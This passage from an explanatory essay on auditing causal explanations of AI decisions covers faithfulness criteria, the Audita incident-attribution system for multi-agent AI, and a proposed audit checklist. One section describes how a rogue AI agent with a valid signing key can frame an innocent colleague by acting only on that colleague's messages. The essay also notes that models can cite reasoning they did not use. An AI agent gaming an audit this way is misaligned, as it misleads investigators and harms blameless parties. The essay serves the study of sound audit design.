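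However, a single score can combine several notions of what makes an explanation good. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) audits explanations of predicted food crises in Madagascar and summarizes the results in a "Trust Score". The score detects unstable or empty explanations, but a stable and detailed explanation could still cite a preempted cause.

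The case for choosing an explanation by its purpose is that one kind often cannot replace another. Yaacov and colleagues point out that an engineer who knows how to reproduce a crash cannot deduce from that how to prevent it. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds a similar split between explanations that cite features whose absence would change a decision and those that cite missing features whose presence would change it, such as a higher income. The two kinds satisfy different sets of formal requirements. Among explanations that apply across a whole model, every decision has one based on presence, but some decisions have none based on absence.

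Khan (2026), in *Why Not?*, builds separate certificates to explain why a satellite scheduler accepted a request, why it rejected one, and what would make a rejected request possible. For many rejections, the certificate is a minimal set of constraints that together rule the request out. On one test schedule, a conventional method that explained decisions afterward named a non-decisive factor in 29% of cases. The method also left out some causes whenever a rejection had several, which can lead an operator to make a correction that has no effect. Khan's certificates passed all 15 checks of the constraints they cited, and all seven of the proposed changes worked. But explaining a scheduler is much easier than explaining a neural network, because a scheduler's constraints come with labels such as "storage" and "deadline".

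The argument from purpose is stronger, but it supports several kinds of certificate rather than several meanings of "faithful". An auditor can certify that a higher score would have led to approval, or that a flag is enough for a denial, without calling either statement a faithful account of the decision. "Faithful" should describe only explanations that name what the model acted on. The company under audit should not choose which question the audit answers. Shanklin and colleagues propose basing that choice on the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves. If a regulator or auditor settles the question on those grounds before running any tests, the company has little room to pick one that favors it.

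### Audita and its three steps

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a working system that certifies actual causes and checks for preemption. It investigates incidents involving AI agents, such as a robot fleet injuring a worker, rather than explanations of one model's output. Every agent signs its messages, cites the earlier messages it is acting on and states the effect it intends. Audita stores the messages in a sealed record, so anyone can detect later forgeries and deletions. An investigator then defines the outcome, such as a robot coming within half a meter of a person.

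Audita's first step is a production gate, which checks whether each command's intended effect occurred and whether an unbroken chain of recorded messages and effects connects it to the outcome. If a supervisor halted a dangerous command before it took effect, the gate excludes that command. The gate is much like Wright's completed-process requirement.

Audita then grades the remaining commands using Halpern's modified definition of an actual cause. If X is a minimal set of commands whose removal prevents the outcome, and W is the set of other facts held at their actual values, then

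- responsibility = 1/(|X| + |W|)

Audita gives each agent the highest grade of any cause that includes one of its messages. If two agents each sent a command that was enough to produce the outcome, only removing both commands would prevent it, so each agent gets 1/2. A failure to act can also be a cause, because Audita includes a variable for any required message that nobody sent.

The order of the steps matters. In CASCADE, this formula alone would give the flag only 1/2, because clearing the flag prevents the denial only if the credit check is held fixed as unrun. If a gate had already removed the low score, clearing the flag alone would prevent the denial, and the flag would get 1.

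Finally, Audita replays the incident without each proposed cause and reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by a margin set in advance. The replay is exact if the investigator can fix the model weights, random seeds and software versions, and runs the replays one at a time, since processing requests together can change how a computer rounds numbers. When the investigator cannot control the model this closely, Audita repeats the replay many times and reports a confidence interval and how closely the replayed actions matched the recorded ones. Audita is designed to risk missing a real cause rather than report a false one.

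### Agreement with NESS

Du and Chen prove that their test agrees with NESS in monotone models, where adding a command can never prevent the outcome. Holding other facts fixed never helps reveal a cause in such a model, so a cause is a minimal set of commands whose removal prevents the outcome. This set must include at least one command from every minimal sufficient set.

If a command belongs to one of these minimal removals, some sufficient set must contain that command and no other removed command. Otherwise, there would have been no need to remove it. The command is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, as NESS requires.

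Now suppose a command belongs to a minimal sufficient set A. No other minimal sufficient set lies inside A, so each of the others contains a command outside A, and removing those commands breaks every set except A. Removing the original command then breaks A too, so that command belongs to some minimal removal.

This proof applies only after the gate has removed the preempted commands. It cannot establish that the gate removed the right ones, because preemption is not monotone: one cause stops another from operating. The gate depends heavily on the agents' citations, which Du and Chen treat as the agents' own claims about why they acted.

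Those claims could be wrong in a way the replay would not detect. Suppose a dispatcher cites two unsafe plans but used only one, and would have used the other if the first were missing. Removing either plan alone would not prevent the accident, but removing both would. The replay would therefore confirm the pair as a cause, and the unused plan would get a responsibility of 1/2 although it was only a backup. Language models' written reasoning raises the same problem, because a model can cite something it did not use.

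### What the tests of Audita found

In one set of tests, a team of language models solved grade-school math problems, and some of the models had duties, such as combining the others' answers by a stated rule. Du and Chen measured each method's error as the distance between the responsibility it assigned and the correct values. The error was 0.589 for a language model acting as judge, 0.223 for Shapley values and 0.159 for the version of Audita that did not require the right answers to the math problems.

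These numbers provide little evidence about the causal analysis. Without its rules about duties, Audita's error was 0.408, the same as for a method that removed one message at a time. The correct values also took duties into account, so Audita had the advantage of using rules similar to those behind the correct values. With the smallest language model, Shapley values had a lower error than Audita (0.041 compared with 0.111).

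On a benchmark of simulated factory accidents, Audita made no errors, while removing one command at a time gave an average error of 0.433. Separate code computed the correct values from the same definitions, so this result is good evidence that the software works, but not that the definitions are right. Two of the scenarios had identical transcripts and differed only in whether a second command had physically taken effect. Methods that read only the transcript had to give the same answer for both, while Audita told them apart. In 300 accidents that no agent had caused, Audita assigned no blame, while the language-model judges always blamed an agent, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

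Du and Chen based the benchmark on 42 public records of robot accidents. In every record with more than one failure, each failure was necessary for the accident, so no record involved duplicative causes. They added cases with duplicative causes because legal and philosophical writers consider them hard. The records suggest that overdetermination may be rare in factories, but they provide little evidence about neural networks, which often contain redundant parts.

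Audita also assumes that investigators can replay the system, that agents influence each other only through recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, Audita missed some of the responsibility but did not assign any agent too much. On old logs that nobody could replay, a reduced version identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, slightly less often than the language-model judges.

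### How an insider can frame an innocent agent

An agent with a valid key can mislead a causal audit without forging anything. Suppose a rogue agent behaves normally unless a certain colleague's routine message arrives, in which case it issues a harmful command and cites the message. The harm would not have occurred without the message, so the innocent colleague is a genuine but-for cause. The signatures are valid, the gate finds an unbroken chain, and the replay confirms a responsibility of 1.

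In a subtler version, the rogue agent is outside the chain. A collision was going to happen whatever its colleague did, and the rogue agent changes its own conduct so that the colleague's message becomes decisive. Du and Chen ran both attacks across 600 incidents, and the innocent colleague's responsibility rose to 1 every time.

However, Audita never found the innocent agent culpable, because culpability also requires that the agent's own conduct broke a duty. It also replayed the rogue agent's declared normal policy, which showed that the rogue agent had made the colleague's message decisive. This protection depends on having the right duties on record. When the researchers changed the standard of duty but not the causal facts, culpability changed in 69.8% of cases.

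A lender could use the same trick. Suppose its model denies anyone who belongs to a minority religion and applies by phone. Such an applicant would have been approved if they had applied online, so applying by phone is a but-for cause of the denial. It is also a NESS cause and an actual cause with a completed process. Yet the explanation "you applied by phone" leaves out religion. Of the five notions compared above, only sufficiency reveals this omission, because applying by phone was not enough by itself for a denial.

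Audita's defense does not carry over, because applying by phone cannot breach a duty. An auditor has to test reasons that the explanation omits, starting with those the law forbids, and report which other factors each stated reason had to combine with to produce the decision. Here, the applicant would also have been approved with a different religion, and applying by phone would have made no difference to an applicant of the majority religion.

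### What carries over to a single model

Much of Audita's procedure would work for auditing a single model. An auditor can first check whether a process ran, then ask what would have happened without it, test each proposed cause by replay, and decline to certify any that fail. Exact replay is often easier with one model than with a group of agents because the auditor has fewer components to control.

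The production gate is harder to transfer to a neural network, because Audita's agents send separate messages with authors and citations, and a network's activations have no authors or citations. An equivalent gate would require the auditor to identify the activations that carry out a step and measure their contribution before and after an intervention, as in tests for self-repair. For CASCADE, the code already shows whether the credit check ran. The proof of agreement with NESS would not carry over to most networks either, because negative weights let one component suppress another.

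### Where the legal analogy breaks down

Courts decide what caused a particular past event, whereas auditors often certify averages. Suppose a lender denies 100 applicants, of whom 90 have only a low score and 10 have both a low score and a flag, and tells all 100 that the score was the reason. The average comprehensiveness of this explanation is 0.9 in both PARALLEL and CASCADE, since removing the low score would reverse 90 of the denials. For the other 10 applicants, however, the explanation is false in CASCADE, while in PARALLEL it names a cause of the denial but is incomplete. The average hides this difference, and the legal tests apply only to individual explanations. An auditor can avoid the problem by judging each explanation and reporting how many passed, with a separate count for overdetermined outcomes.

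A second difference is that an auditor can rerun a model, which no court can do with history. This makes the but-for test easier to apply, but removing one fact still gives the wrong answer when another fact was enough on its own. The test can also take many runs if the auditor cannot make the model's outputs repeatable. Suppose the auditor finds that changing a fact lowers the rate of denials by 20 percentage points. By Du and Chen's formula, certifying with 95% confidence that the true fall is at least 10 points would take about 880 runs with the change and another 880 without it.

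Choosing a baseline is a more serious problem, because an ablation usually has no counterpart to negligence law's standard of careful conduct. Audita can sometimes base the baseline on a duty. For example, if a supervisor failed to order a halt, the replay inserts the halt that the supervisor's registered policy would have produced.

A credit score has no legal duty that could set the baseline, but the purpose of the explanation can still narrow the choice, as when a notice compares an applicant with people near the cutoff for approval. If several baselines remain reasonable, the auditor should try more than one. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) recommends a similar workflow for models that detect product defects. The auditor first fixes the intended use of the explanation, and later checks whether the results depend on what replaces the removed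 parts of the image. This workflow makes the choice of baseline visible and easier to challenge, but does not give it the authority of a legal duty.

Finally, many model outputs are matters of degree, whereas the house in *Kingston* either burned or did not. Suppose a model's support for a denial is 0.97 with both a flag and a low score, 0.95 with either alone, and 0.05 with neither. Removing one fact lowers the support by 0.02, which counts as an effect if the auditor's margin is 0.01 but not if it is 0.05. Removing both lowers it by 0.92, which counts under either margin.

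If the model turns its score into a decision, the auditor can avoid the problem by explaining the decision. Otherwise, the auditor has to define an event, such as support above 0.5, or set a margin before testing. Audita also needs a definite event, and Du and Chen say it cannot handle harm that accumulates without crossing a threshold.

### A minimum audit report

These problems suggest five things that any audit report should state.

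- The causal claim it certifies, and the output to which the claim applies.
- The baseline, the reason for choosing it, and whether others gave the same result.
- The effects of removing facts or components together as well as one at a time.
- Whether the auditor inspected the model's internal steps, and how they were identified.
- Which possible causes and combinations the auditor did not test.

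*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a similar checklist for claims that a small circuit carries out a task. In its prototype, a language model checks whether a written explanation contains evidence for each item. This could catch a missing test but cannot establish that the evidence is correct, so somebody still has to rerun the experiments.

The next table applies the five items to a lender that gives "low credit score" as its reason for denying the applicant with both a flag and a low score.

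| Item | PARALLEL | CASCADE |
|---|---|---|
| Claim under audit | The low score led to this denial | The low score led to this denial |
| Baseline | No flag, passing score | No flag, passing score |
| Result if only the score changes | Denial | Denial |
| Result if only the flag changes | Denial | Denial |
| Result if both change | Approval | Approval |
| Internal steps | The credit check ran and the applicant failed | The credit check did not run |
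| Not tested | Nothing, as the model uses only two facts | Nothing, as the model uses only two facts |
| Finding | True, but omits the flag | False |

An auditor without access to the internal steps would have identical reports for the two lenders up to that row, and would have to leave the finding open. The auditor could still certify that either fact was enough for a denial and that the applicant would have to change both to be approved. That would be useful to the applicant, but it would not certify that the explanation is faithful.

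For a realistic model, the list of things not tested would be much longer. A model with only 30 input features has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so auditors should at least state the size of the largest groups they tested and how they chose which groups to test. A search of the network's internal components would leave far more combinations untested.

Interpretability teams at two companies that build AI models have moved away from seeking a complete account of them. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has shifted toward work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 18 months, partly because of a growing need to find out why models misbehaved in particular incidents. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar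 move by Google DeepMind's team away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is optimistic about such work, and argues for the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. But understanding what each neuron responds to would not by itself show which neurons produced a given output.

An auditor can reject an explanation without a complete account of what caused the decision. If the explanation cites a credit check, evidence that the check never ran is enough. Certifying that an explanation omits nothing is much harder, because the auditor would have to rule out every other cause. For now, an audit of a large model can certify the reasons it tested, but not that they were the only ones.
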